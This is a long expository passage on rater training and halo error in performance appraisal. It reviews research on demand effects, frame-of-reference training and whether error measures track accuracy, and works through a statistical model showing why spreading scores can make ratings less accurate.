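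The setting was also artificial. Seventy-two students rated an instructor in an experiment, whereas a supervisor at work will keep seeing the ratee every day and usually has to explain the rating in person. Supervisors therefore have reasons for leniency that the students lacked, and a warning against it might correct a real error at work that was weaker or absent in the laboratory. Only ratings made at work could settle this, but researchers there rarely have true scores. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes mostly from laboratories, and a small study from 1980 still has some influence. The online textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 2* cites it in a passage on what kind of rater training works.

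### Trainees who give the trainer what he wants

Bernardin and Buckley developed the argument in 1981, writing that error training teaches raters "a response set of low mean ratings with low intercorrelations across dimensions". They added that the training makes its purpose very plain. Trainees who have just heard that similar scores are an error know what the experimenter hopes to see, and may vary their scores more to be polite or to do well. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It would mean that some of the reported reductions in halo reflected cooperation with the person running the session rather than lasting habits.

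A demand effect is hard to distinguish from successful training, because a trainee who avoids halo because the trainer disapproves of it produces the same scores as one who has been convinced. The purpose of accuracy training is also obvious to trainees, but they cannot become accurate just by wanting to please the trainer. They have to know something about the ratee's work, whereas they can reduce halo at will by changing a few numbers. A fall in halo is therefore weak evidence of learning, and a rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence.

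One way to look for a demand effect is to check whether trained raters rate differently when the ratings are not for the researcher. Warmke and Billings came close to this test in 1979 with 52 nurse supervisors, who rated their own staff nurses both for the experiment and for the hospital's administration. They divided the supervisors into groups that had a lecture, had a discussion, worked on constructing a new rating scale, or had no training. Hartog reports that the training affected the experimental ratings, but that the groups no longer differed in the later administrative ratings.

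We would expect this if the supervisors had been cooperating with the researchers. Warmke and Billings suggested that training may not carry over to administrative ratings unless researchers also account for influences such as performance pay and political pressure. The effects of training may also have faded with time. In Bernardin's 1978 study, the students with the fullest training made the fewest errors at first, but the groups later no longer differed. Latham and colleagues still found effects after six months, though on tests the researchers had set.

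If error-trained raters change their scores only to please the trainer, the loss of accuracy may be brief, but it still does harm. A department that tells its supervisors to avoid high scores and then checks their averages gives them a continuing reason to keep scores low, and any accuracy they lose by doing so doesn't depend on whether they believe in the rule.

### Teaching raters a common standard

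Bernardin and Buckley proposed to teach raters how to observe and judge work instead of how their scores should look. They recommended that raters keep a formal diary of what they see. In the 1977 study, Bernardin and Walter had some students keep diaries of their instructors' behaviour for ten weeks, and credited the diaries alone with an increase in agreement between raters.

The main part of the proposal was frame-of-reference training. It starts from the idea that people carry their own theories of good performance, so the same behaviour can seem effective to one rater and ineffective to another. *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes* (Stamoulis and Cotten, 2004) describes the steps. Trainees read a description of the job and discuss its duties and qualifications. They then rate three short accounts of outstanding, average and unsatisfactory performance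 in the job, and write down their reasons. The trainer gives and explains the correct rating for each account, and the group discusses where its own ratings differed.

Trainees did not get this feedback under Pulakos's error-training script. With it, a trainee who gave five 6s learns which of them should have been lower and why, and if all five were right, the trainer has no reason to object. The feedback requires no assumption about how scores should be distributed.

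Bernardin and Buckley wanted employers to identify the raters whose standards differed from the organization's and train only them, since raters who already shared its standards would have little to learn. Most later researchers trained whole groups instead, and they generally found that accuracy improved.

The method depends on the ratings presented as correct actually being correct. In the original proposal, these came from the organization's own workers and supervisors, who may share a mistaken idea of good work, as Heneman feared the 27 undergraduates did. Cotten's experiment showed that training can spread such an idea. She trained students to rate professors by a standard that deliberately included false information. For each dimension, she took at least one behaviour that students in a pilot study had considered ineffective and falsely told the trainees that educational research had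 found it effective. The trained students' idea of a good professor moved further towards the false standard than the untrained students' did.

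## The view that error measures say little about accuracy

An employer that has trained its supervisors usually has no true scores to compare their ratings with. It can only compute halo, leniency and spread, which researchers for decades took as signs of accuracy. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Kevin Murphy, William Balzer and several other psychologists tested that assumption and concluded that these measures carry almost no information about accuracy. If the psychologists are right, an employer cannot tell from a fall in halo after training whether the ratings got better or worse.

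### The correlation between error and accuracy

Murphy and Balzer's *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined 10 studies, with a total sample of 1,096, that had measured both errors and accuracy. It correlated halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, which corresponds to about a quarter of one percent of shared variance (.05 squared). The correlations should have been substantial if these patterns were good signs of inaccuracy.

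An average correlation near zero could hide a strong link between error measures and accuracy in some kinds of study. Murphy and Balzer looked for conditions that changed the link and found none. They also estimated how much the correlations varied, after correcting for unreliable measures and restricted samples. The 90th percentile, which only one correlation in ten should exceed, averaged .11, or about 1 percent of shared variance. They advised against using error measures as indirect signs of accuracy.

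Ten studies are few for finding such conditions, and links in opposite directions might plausibly cancel out. The most lenient raters will be furthest from the true average in a group that scores too high, but closest to it in a group that scores too low. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes*, a master's thesis that Balzer advised, found a group that scored too low. His student raters looked neither lenient nor severe when compared with the midpoint of the scale, but most were too severe when compared with the true scores, and the more lenient ones came closer to the true average. So even where leniency and accuracy are related, a researcher without true scores cannot tell whether lenient raters are more or less accurate.

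In his 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo*, William Cooper discussed several studies in which raters with more halo were slightly more accurate. He suggested that some raters use their beliefs about which qualities go together as a shortcut. For example, a rater who clearly saw that a manager kept an interview in order, but hardly noticed how he dealt with conflict, can guess the second score from the first. If the two skills usually go together, the guess will be better than a random one, and it will also raise the rater's halo.

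Two later experiments that Tallarigo describes partly fit this explanation. In 1986, Murphy and Balzer found that people who rated performances a day after seeing them showed more halo than people who rated them at once, and were more accurate on two of Cronbach's components, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. They thought the delayed raters had relied on general knowledge that happened to be correct. A year later, Kozlowski and Kirsch found that raters with more halo had better differential accuracy but worse stereotype accuracy.

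### Halo measures that disagree

Researchers have to agree on how to measure halo before they can ask how it affects accuracy. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo and no consistent connection between researchers' definitions and the statistics they computed. The statistics were not strongly related to one another or to accuracy.

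Fisicaro and Vance (1994), in *Comments on the Measurement of Halo*, name the two most common measures of halo, the correlation between dimensions and the standard deviation of each ratee's scores. These can contradict each other even when the rater has not squeezed scores towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater gives three people 6, 5 and 4 for clarity and 3, 2 and 1 for correctness. The two dimensions correlate perfectly, which indicates the strongest possible halo. But each person's scores have a standard deviation of 1.50, which suggests very little halo. The standard deviation is large only because this rater scores everyone three points lower on correctness.

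Pulakos and two colleagues showed in 1986 that the measures of halo agree once the researcher standardizes the scores on each dimension. In the example, subtracting each dimension's average leaves 1, 0 and −1 on both, so the standard deviation within each person falls to zero, which, like the correlation, indicates the strongest possible halo. They recommended using the correlation. Following this advice removes one source of confusion, but the correlation may still reflect either the ratees or the rater.

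Balzer and Sulsky doubted that halo was useful for judging the quality of ratings, and suggested using it to study how raters think. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt went further in 1993, in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*. They took the traditional idea of halo apart into four claims:

- Halo error is common.
- It is an error by the rater, with a true and an illusory part.
- It raises the correlations between dimensions, because a general evaluation influences specific judgments.
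- It does harm, so raters should avoid it or researchers should remove it.

They considered each of these claims wrong or problematic and proposed a moratorium on using halo measures to judge outcomes in applied research. Under the moratorium, researchers would not treat lower halo as evidence that a training course or new rating form had worked.

The psychologist David Funder (1987) had made a similar point about research on social judgment in general. *Errors and Mistakes* distinguishes an error, a departure from some model of how people should judge, from a mistake about the real world. Bernardin and Pence had questioned the assumption that the dimensions of a job are unrelated. That assumption is a model of this kind, so a rater can depart from it without making a mistake.

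The moratorium did not last everywhere. Eckes and Jin (2022), writing about language tests, still list both of the usual measures of halo among the more common ways to detect it. They also describe newer methods based on statistical models of the rating process.

### Do ratings follow the true correlations?

Murphy and his critics disagreed most about where the correlations in a set of ratings come from. Cooper and Borman both thought the true correlations between job dimensions are likely to be fairly high. If this true halo were the main source, raters who watched people perform consistently across dimensions should show much more halo than raters who watched people perform unevenly.

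Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, tested this by showing people sets of videotapes that differed widely in true halo. Some rated the tapes immediately and others after a delay. True halo affected the correlations in their ratings only slightly, and only extreme differences between the sets had a reliable effect. Raters overestimated the correlations only when the true correlations were small.

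This is a problem for the explanation that halo is high at work because employees are consistent, since the ratings hardly followed the ratees. It is also a problem for the traditional view, which expects raters to add correlation whatever the true level is.

Charles Lance and Sebastiano Fisicaro argued that the second result was misleading, because carelessness and other random errors weaken correlations. If a rater's scores contain enough noise, the correlation between two dimensions can fall below the true one even though the rater's general impression raises it. Researchers had called such a shortfall "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) presented a causal model of halo to show how it could arise.

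We can see the idea in a simplified version. Suppose that a rating depends on the ratee's true score, on the rater's general impression of the ratee, and on chance. Put everything on a standard scale, let *a* be the weight of the true score and *b* the weight of the impression, and suppose that the impression is unrelated to the true scores. Then:

correlation between two rated dimensions = (a² × true correlation) + b²

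The first part is the true correlation after noise has weakened it, and the second is what the general impression adds. If *a* is .70, each dimension has a correlational accuracy of .70. The next table compares raters with no halo with raters whose general impression adds .21 to every correlation.

| True correlation | Ratings without halo | Ratings with halo | Halo ratings minus true correlation |
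|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .05 | .26 | +.16 |
| .80 | .39 | .60 | −.20 |

The raters in the third column have the same amount of halo in both rows. But if we subtract the true correlation from the correlation between their ratings, as researchers usually did, they appear to add halo when the true correlation is .10 and remove it when the true correlation is .80. With these numbers, the switch comes at a true correlation of .41. The table also reproduces the small effect of true halo. The true correlations differ by .70, but the correlations between ratings differ by only .34, because noise weakens the first part of the formula in both rows.

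So raters with steady positive halo and imperfect accuracy could have produced both of Murphy and Reynolds's findings. Lance and colleagues reanalysed Murphy and Reynolds's data and Kozlowski and Kirsch's, and found support for this explanation. They suggested that positive halo may be more widespread than researchers had recently come to think.

The reanalysis is good evidence that an apparent shortfall can hide positive halo, but it does not prove that every shortfall does. Some raters may separate related skills too much. To distinguish them from raters who are merely noisy, a researcher needs true scores, from which to determine the true correlation and the raters' accuracy. Lance and Fisicaro's argument therefore supports the existence of halo error, but it does not make a halo statistic more useful to an employer who has only the ratings.

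### What kind of process halo is

Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, also compared three explanations of how raters produce halo. Under the general impression model, a student who thinks well of a teacher overall lets that opinion raise every score. Under the salient dimension model, the student is struck by one quality, such as humour, and lets it raise the scores for the others. Under the inadequate discrimination model, the student cannot tell clarity from organization and gives both the same score. Lance and colleagues found that the general impression model best accounted for the halo in their ratings.

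Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) thought that the cause of halo might depend on the circumstances. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, they set up conditions that should have favoured each of three explanations in turn. General impressions still influenced raters, even in the conditions designed to favour the other two explanations. The researchers proposed defining halo error as the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities.

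This is one of the claims that Murphy, Jako and Anhalt had called wrong or problematic, and on this point the experiments favour the older view. Solomonson and Lance (1997) added in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* that the effect of the general impression did not depend on how closely the dimensions were really related. Raters used both their memory of a person's behaviour and their overall opinion of the person, and the two influences worked independently. In the formula, *b* stayed about the same when the true correlation changed.

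Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found little support for the idea that some raters are more prone to halo than others and should be sent for training. In their laboratory study, they measured each rater's halo error more than once. When the same rater saw the same people in different episodes, the two measurements correlated at only .20 on average, and when both the people and the episodes changed, they correlated at .18. Halo was moderately stable only when raters saw the same people in the same episodes. In ratings of real teachers, the correlations were also very low when the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester changed. Murphy and Anhalt concluded that halo depends partly on the situation in which someone makes a rating.

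Some of this instability may come from the measurements, since halo error is a difference between correlations, and correlations over a few ratees are imprecise. But the moderate stability on identical tapes suggests that the measure was not all noise. The instability is also compatible with the general impression model, because the same rater may have a strong impression of one teacher and a weak impression of another. A trainer who identifies the raters with the most halo this year may therefore find that different raters have the most next year.

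### The rater's share of a rating

Researchers can also estimate how much of a rating depends on who gave it by having several people rate the same employee on several dimensions. If all of one rater's scores rise and fall together but do not match anyone else's, researchers attribute the variation to that rater and call it the idiosyncratic rater effect. Hoffman and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, cite two estimates of it. Mount and colleagues put it at 72 percent of the variance in ratings, and Scullen and colleagues at an average of 58 percent across two samples. The employee's overall performance as all the raters saw it accounted for much less. *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, a commentary on hiring tests, gives Scullen's figure for this as 21 to 25 percent.

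In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) analysed ratings of 520 managers drawn at random from a database of 22,420. Each manager had been rated by a supervisor, a peer, a subordinate and themselves. Scores on different dimensions correlated at an average of .81 when the same person gave them. When two different people rated a manager, their scores correlated at .18 on the same dimension and .13 on different dimensions. Who gave a score therefore predicted it far better than which dimension it was for.

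Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones read this kind of result as evidence of large halo errors. They counted the part of a rater's impression that other raters share as true, and the part unique to that rater as halo error. On this basis, they estimated in 2000 that halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33 percent in supervisors' ratings and by 63 percent in peers' ratings. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (2005), they analysed 90 years of studies and still found a general factor common to all the dimensions after allowing for halo and three other kinds of measurement error, which is strong evidence for true halo in job performance.

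Lance and Hoffman's group objected to the rule that whatever is unique to one rater's ratings must be wrong. A manager's boss and subordinates deal with him in different roles and see him do different things, so they can disagree and all be right. If the unique part of their ratings were pure bias, it should not predict anything else about the ratee's work. In a 1992 study of 261 Air Force mechanics, Lance and two colleagues correlated that unique part with the mechanics' mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction. A later study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties gave much the same result.

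These studies show that some of what looks like halo is information about the ratee, but not that most of it is, since half of the 16 correlations were not significant. The explanation from roles also has a weakness, because Mount and colleagues found that two peers agree with each other no better than a peer and a boss do, although the peers see the manager in the same role. Lance and Hoffman's group accept that individual raters of the same rank differ greatly. Some of these differences may come from having seen different events, but nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much is observation and how much is prejudice.

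### When a general impression is useful

Employers check their hiring tests against performance ratings, so researchers can test whether halo makes ratings less accurate without needing true scores. If it does, test scores should predict ratings less well when halo is high. According to a summary by Lance and Hoffman's group, a 1990 field study by Barry Nathan and Nancy Tippins found that hiring tests predicted ratings better when there was more halo.

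The study bears on a 1980 proposal by Landy and others to make ratings purer by statistically removing from each dimension whatever an overall rating could predict. The Center for Effective Organizations' *Research and Insights Archive* lists a paper in which Nathan and Tippins tested whether this would produce "purer" or "poorer" ratings. If hiring tests predict high-halo ratings best, the overall impression probably contains a good part of what the tests predict, and removing it would remove that part too.

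Nathan and Tippins's result may, however, show only that random error is worse than halo. A supervisor who hardly knows an employee, or who fills in the form carelessly, will give scores that vary at random from one dimension to the next. These scores will show little halo, and no test will predict them well. The result is also about predicting how good employees are overall, and a supervisor can judge that correctly while misjudging their particular strengths.

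*Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, a later study of retail sales staff, makes the same distinction clearer. The staff completed a questionnaire with three scales, covering how they dealt with people, their emotions and energy, and how far they preferred to work alone. Their supervisors rated them about eight weeks later. None of the three scales correlated with the ratings, but a scale that combined them did. This can happen when each scale's correlation is too weak to detect. If three unrelated scales each correlated at .12 with the ratings, their sum would correlate at about .21. The researchers concluded that the supervisors' ratings were mainly global impressions, and that these impressions were useful measures of overall performance.

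Whether a global impression is useful depends on what it is based on. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt thought that halo might improve supervisors' ratings, because supervisors know the job and the worker well. Michela (2022), in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching*, argues that this does not apply to students. In a Serra and McNeely study that Michela cites, students rated how likely it was that their instructor had a pet tiger, or had tears with magical healing powers. Answers to such questions correlated at .23 with students' overall rating of the instructor. Michela also cites a review in which, in five of six studies, students from higher-rated courses got lower marks in the next course. If students' impressions are as poor a guide to teaching as this suggests, halo copies the same bad information into every answer.

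Michela was replying to Cannon and Cipriani, who thought halo did not make it harder to tell good teachers from bad ones, though it would hide an individual teacher's strengths and weaknesses. They had shown that students' answers about whether they could see, hear and find a seat varied with the actual size of the room, even after allowing for halo. Michela objected that this was a poor test, because raters are least likely to show halo on such concrete questions. Students have much more room for interpretation when they rate whether an explanation was clear.

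### Halo measured against true halo

These results leave open whether halo would predict accuracy if researchers measured it against the right standard. Fisicaro argued in the late 1980s that they should use absolute halo error, the absolute difference between the correlation in a rater's scores and the true correlation. This measure counts too little halo as an error, as well as too much.

Tallarigo computed both this measure and the usual one. His students watched four of eight videotaped lectures, in which drama students played graduate students teaching psychology. They rated each lecturer from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, such as grasp of the material. Some rated the lecturers immediately, and others waited one, two or seven days, but the delay made little difference to most of the results. Because the students saw 14 different combinations of tapes, the true halo varied from about .40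 to .99. It averaged about .95, so nearly every lecturer was either good on all the dimensions or bad on all of them.

The next table shows how the two measures were related to accuracy for the 293 students in the analysis.

| Measure of halo | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the ratings alone | More accurate | Less accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
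| Distance from the true correlation | No clear link | No clear link | Less accurate | Less accurate |

More ordinary halo, which is measured from the ratings alone, mostly went with more accuracy. But more halo error, measured as the distance from true halo, went with less accuracy on the two components that depend on telling the dimensions apart. The same ratings therefore support opposite conclusions about halo, and only the second measure was related to accuracy in the way a measure of error should be. Ordinary halo was positively related to differential accuracy on the tapes where true halo was highest, and mostly unrelated to it on the others.

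By the ordinary measure, Tallarigo's students showed a great deal of halo, with correlations of roughly .80 or more. But 88 percent of the correlations were below the true figure for the tapes they saw, and he concluded that the students had separated the dimensions too much. Lance and Fisicaro's argument suggests that some of the students may instead have had positive halo and too much noise. According to the formula above, students with a correlational accuracy of .90 and no halo would show a correlation of only .77 on tapes with a true correlation of .95. Each student's correlation also rested on only four lecturers, which makes it very imprecise.

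Fisicaro also proposed in 1988 that the relation between halo and accuracy is curved, with accuracy falling when raters show either more or less halo than they should. An ordinary correlation can miss such a relation completely. Suppose four raters differ from true halo by −.30, −.10, +.10 and +.30, and their ratings are on average 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 of a point from the true scores. The correlation between their halo and their distance from the true scores is exactly 0, but it is 1.00 if we ignore the signs of the halo differences. Palmer, Feldman and Thomas (2009) tested the proposal in *Examination and Measurement of Halo Via Curvilinear Regression* and found evidence for the curve.

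This may partly explain Murphy and Balzer's average of .05, since raters falling on both sides of the right amount of halo could have lowered the correlations. It does not weaken their advice, because an employer who computes halo from the ratings alone still cannot tell what the right amount is. Palmer and colleagues concluded that low correlations between dimensions, much like high ones, may be a sign of inaccurate ratings. A trainer who looked only at the high correlations in Tallarigo's experiment would have told the students to reduce their halo, which would have moved most of them further from the true figure.

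## How spreading scores removes true information: a calculation

Telling raters to vary their scores more can make their ratings less accurate, even if the raters are careful and unbiased. A small model shows why, and when the same advice helps. The model requires the true scores and the amount of noise, which trainers don't know, so nobody can use it to work out how much halo a real set of ratings should show.

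### A careful rater with imperfect readings

Suppose each true score is the sum of two parts. One is the ratee's general level, which is the same on every dimension and has a variance of 1 across ratees. The other is specific to the dimension, has a variance of 0.5, and is uncorrelated with the general level and with the specific parts of other dimensions. True scores on any two dimensions then have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 1.5 each, so they correlate at 1/1.5 = .67.

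The rater cannot see the true scores. On each dimension the rater gets a reading, which is the true score plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. The noise stands for whatever makes an honest judgment miss, such as a passage read too quickly. Suppose also that the form has so many dimensions that the noise cancels out in the ratee's average, so the rater knows the general level exactly. The only decision left is how far apart to put the scores:

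rating = ratee's mean + k × (reading − ratee's mean)

A rater with a k of 1 records the readings unchanged. A k below 1 pulls a ratee's scores together, which looks like halo, and a k above 1 spreads them apart. Telling raters to avoid similar scores in effect tells them to raise k.

In the next table, a written answer has a general level of 4. Two of its true scores are 0.7 above that level and two are 0.7 below it, and the noise moves each reading up or down by 0.7.

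| Scores | Clarity | Correctness | Completeness | Tone | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| k = 0.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| k = 1 (the readings) | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.49 |
| k = 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.23 |

The clarity reading is 1.4 above the answer's mean. Half of that is real and half is noise, and the rater can't tell which is which, so the best guess is half the difference. On correctness and completeness, the noise has cancelled the real differences, and no value of k can recover them. Spreading the scores exaggerates the differences on clarity and tone and doesn't help with the other two.

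### The error for any amount of spread

A reading differs from the ratee's mean by the specific part, S, plus the noise, N. The rating is therefore the mean plus k(S + N), while the true score is the mean plus S. Subtracting one from the other leaves an error of (k − 1)S + kN. Since S and N are unrelated, their contributions to the squared error add up:

average squared error = 0.5(k − 1)² + 0.5k² = 0.25 + (k − 0.5)²

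The term 0.5(k − 1)² is the error from misstating real differences, and it is zero when k is 1. The term 0.5k² is the error from letting noise into the ratings, and it is zero when k is 0. Their sum is smallest when k is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. To reduce the error further, a rater needs better readings.

Two rated dimensions share the general level, which has a variance of 1, and each has a total variance of 1 + k², so they correlate at 1/(1 + k²). From the same quantities, correlational accuracy is (1 + 0.5k)/√(1.5(1 + k²)).

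| k | Average squared error | Correlational accuracy | Correlation between rated dimensions | SD within a ratee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | .82 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | .88 | .96 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | .91 | .80 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | .90 | .67 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | .89 | .61 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | .87 | .50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | .79 | .31 | 1.50 |
| True scores | 0 | 1.00 | .67 | 0.71 |

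The most accurate rater's scores show more halo than the true scores by both usual measures. The dimensions correlate at .80 rather than .67, and each ratee's scores lie closer together than they should. A trainer who saw the .80 would probably tell this rater to differentiate more, even if the trainer knew the true figure. If the rater then moved to a k of 1, the squared error would double. At a k of 1.5, it would be five times the original.

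Spreading the scores loses information because the general level then accounts for less of the variance in the ratings and noise accounts for more. At a k of 0.5, the general level accounts for 80 percent of the variance and noise for 10 percent. At a k of 1.5, the shares are 31 percent and 35 percent. The rater still knows each ratee's general level perfectly, but someone who looks at a single column of scores can infer it much less accurately.

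Ratings that match the true correlation are not necessarily the most accurate. The rater with a k of 0.71 reproduces the true correlation and spread exactly, but is less accurate than the rater with a k of 0.5. Fisicaro's absolute halo error, the distance from the true correlation, would rank these two raters in the wrong order. His idea that the relation between halo and accuracy is curved fits the model, as it fitted the ratings that Palmer and colleagues studied. In the model, though, error is lowest when the correlation is a little above the true one.

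A rater who reports unaltered readings shows a correlation of only .50. This is the shortfall that Lance and colleagues traced to random error.

### Kelley's estimate and Cronbach's rule

Psychometricians had the main result long before the dispute over rater training. Kelley's *Fundamentals of Statistics* (1947) covers the problem of estimating a person's true score from a test that is not perfectly reliable. The estimate is a weighted average:

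estimated true score = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × observed score

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. If a test has a reliability of .80 and a mean of 100, the estimated true score for someone who scores 130 is 124. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) notes that everyone's estimate is the group mean when reliability is 0 and their own observed score when reliability is 1.

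In the model, half the variance of the readings around a ratee's mean is real, so their reliability and the best k are both .50. The rater is applying Kelley's formula with the ratee's own mean in place of the group's. Brennan's formulas give error variances of 0.50 for the raw readings and 0.25 for the estimates, as in the table.

Brennan thinks the smaller error has a substantial drawback. The estimates are biased, too low for people above the mean and too high for people below it. If an answer's clarity is truly one point above its general level, the most accurate rater will on average rate its clarity only half a point above that level. Feedback based on these ratings would understate an employee's one outstanding strength.

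Each person also has a different estimate for every group they belong to, so the rater's choice of the ratee's own mean is open to challenge. Suppose that two answers both get a clarity reading of 4, but one has a general level of 5 and the other of 3. The most accurate rater gives the first a 4.5 for clarity and the second a 3.5. The answers looked equally clear, but the better one got a higher clarity score because it was better at other things. Opponents of halo object to this, and they have a point about fairness. The practice is more accurate on average, but it can be unjust to the author of the weaker answer if that answer really was as clear as it looked.

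Cronbach reached the same principle for judges of people. His rule was that the spread of a judge's predictions should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and the truth. His example was a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. He thought a teacher who knows this figure would be unwise to give estimates with the same spread, unless the teacher was a perfect judge.

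If the teacher's estimates correlate at .40 with the true IQs, they are most accurate with a standard deviation of 0.40 × 16 = 6.4. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 14.7 points. It would be 16.0 if the teacher gave every pupil the average IQ, and 17.5 if the teacher spread the estimates as widely as the true IQs. So a teacher with real insight into the pupils can make larger errors than one with none by overstating the differences between them. Cronbach saw this as reversing the view that any information with some validity improves a judgment. He cited evidence from Gage that judges predict a stranger better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

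Cronbach also had real data from eight candidates for interviewing jobs at Cornell, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to eight questions. One candidate judged very well which questions would get high answers on average, with a correlation of .92. But this candidate expected the averages to vary with a standard deviation of .76, when the actual figure was .44. By Cronbach's formula, that gives an average squared error of about 0.16 per question. The lowest possible error with the same correlation was 0.03, and predicting the same average for every question would have given 0.19. Cronbach warned against generalizing from so few people, but in this case exaggerating the differences between questions removed most of the benefit of good judgment.

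### Pulling estimates towards the centre

People seem to make this kind of adjustment without instruction. When they reproduce the length of a line from memory, they tend to make long lines too short and short lines too long, which psychologists call the central tendency bias. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea argued in 2000 that this bias improves accuracy. In their category adjustment model, a person remembers each object inexactly but knows roughly what the whole set is like, and the estimate is a weighted average of the memory and the centre of the set. The centre should get more weight when the memory is less exact, and none when the person has just measured the object with a ruler.

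*Children use categories to maximize accuracy in estimation* (Duffy, Huttenlocher and Crawford, 2006) tested this with 60 five-year-olds and 40 seven-year-olds. Each child saw 36 fish, one at a time for two seconds, and after each one adjusted a second fish to match its fatness from memory. Both age groups pulled their estimates towards the centre. For each extra pixel of fatness, the five-year-olds' errors shifted 0.22 to 0.26 of a pixel towards too thin, and the seven-year-olds' errors shifted 0.17 to 0.18. This gives a k of about 0.75 for the younger children and 0.83 for the older ones, which fits the prediction if younger children remember less exactly.

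Two of these researchers later disagreed about what such experiments show. Duffy and Smith (2017), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, repeated one of the 2000 experiments with 41 people who each reproduced 192 lines. They found a pull towards the most recent lines rather than the average of all lines so far, and no sign that people had learned what the whole set was like. Crawford (2019), in *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination*, answered their similar criticism of a 2010 experiment by arguing that their method could hardly detect a pull towards the overall average, because that average barely changes late in an experiment. In a different analysis of the same data, the overall average had a weight of .11 in one experiment and .15 in another, and the last three lines had weights of .09 and .07.

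Both sides of this dispute accept that people's estimates are pulled toward a centre, but they disagree about which centre. A pull of the right size reduces error with either one. If the true sizes have a variance of 1 and people's memories have noise with a variance of 0.5, the raw memories have a mean squared error of 0.50. Moving each estimate a third of the way to the overall average reduces this to 0.33, and moving it a third of the way to the average of the last three objects reduces it to 0.37. But lines and fish are easier to judge than employees, and these experiments do not show that supervisors who bunch their scores do so by the right amount.

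### When spreading helps

Some raters do bunch their scores too much. The rater with a k of 0.2 gives each ratee nearly the same score on every dimension, and the correlation between dimensions is .96. Spreading the scores helps this rater at first, lowering the squared error from 0.34 to 0.25 as k rises to 0.5. The gain then shrinks until it is gone at a k of 0.8, and beyond that the ratings are less accurate than they were at 0.2. The advice to spread scores is right for this rater, but it doesn't include a stopping point.

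The best stopping point depends on how noisy the readings are. In the next table, only the variance of the noise changes.

| Variance of the noise | Best k | Error at best k | Error at k = 1 | Correlation between rated dimensions at best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.10 | .71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | .80 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.50 | .89 |

Raters who know less should show more halo. A supervisor who works beside an employee all day can report almost the full differences in the readings with little risk. A supervisor who has seen the employee twice should keep the scores close together, and would do four times as badly by reporting every apparent difference in full. Telling both supervisors to reduce halo does more harm to the second, whose scores will also look more in need of correction. The same applies to different scores on one form. A rater who can check whether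 an answer is correct but has only a vague feeling about its tone has good reason to let the correctness score differ more from the answer's average than the tone score does.

### Stretching differences and inventing them

So far the rater has only stretched differences that the readings contain. This keeps each ratee's dimensions in the same order, so the rater's opinion of what each ratee does best stays the same. But a trainee can also satisfy the trainer by inventing differences, like the trainee who changes two of five 6s to 4s.

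The rater with a k of 0.5 could bring the correlation between dimensions down from .80 to the true .67 in at least three ways. The rater could observe so well that the noise disappears, stretch the existing differences until k is 0.71, or keep k at 0.5 and add arbitrary ups and downs with a variance of 0.25.

| How the rater lowers the correlation | Correlation between rated dimensions | Average squared error | Correlational accuracy |
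|---|---|---|---|
| No change | .80 | 0.25 | .91 |
| Perfect observation | .67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stretching | .67 | 0.29 | .90 |
| Inventing | .67 | 0.50 | .83 |

The halo measures, including the standard deviation within each ratee, are identical in the last three rows, so nobody could tell from the ratings whether the rater had become perfect or had doubled the error. Arbitrary changes do more damage than stretching because they add new error. Anyone who later learns from the scores, including an AI developer who trains a model on them, will mistake that error for real differences between the dimensions.

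The row for perfect observation shows an ideal, but training can move people towards it. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), a meta-analysis of training in judging other people, found that training significantly increased accuracy in adults, and that the kind of training mattered more than its length. In the model, such training reduces the noise, and halo falls as a side effect.

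### A wrong general impression

The model has so far left out the strongest reason to train away halo, which is that a rater's overall opinion may be wrong. Suppose each rater's impression of a ratee contains an error with a variance of 0.5, which raises or lowers all of that ratee's scores together. This assumption is consistent with Solomonson and Lance's finding that the effect of a general impression does not depend on how closely the dimensions are really related.

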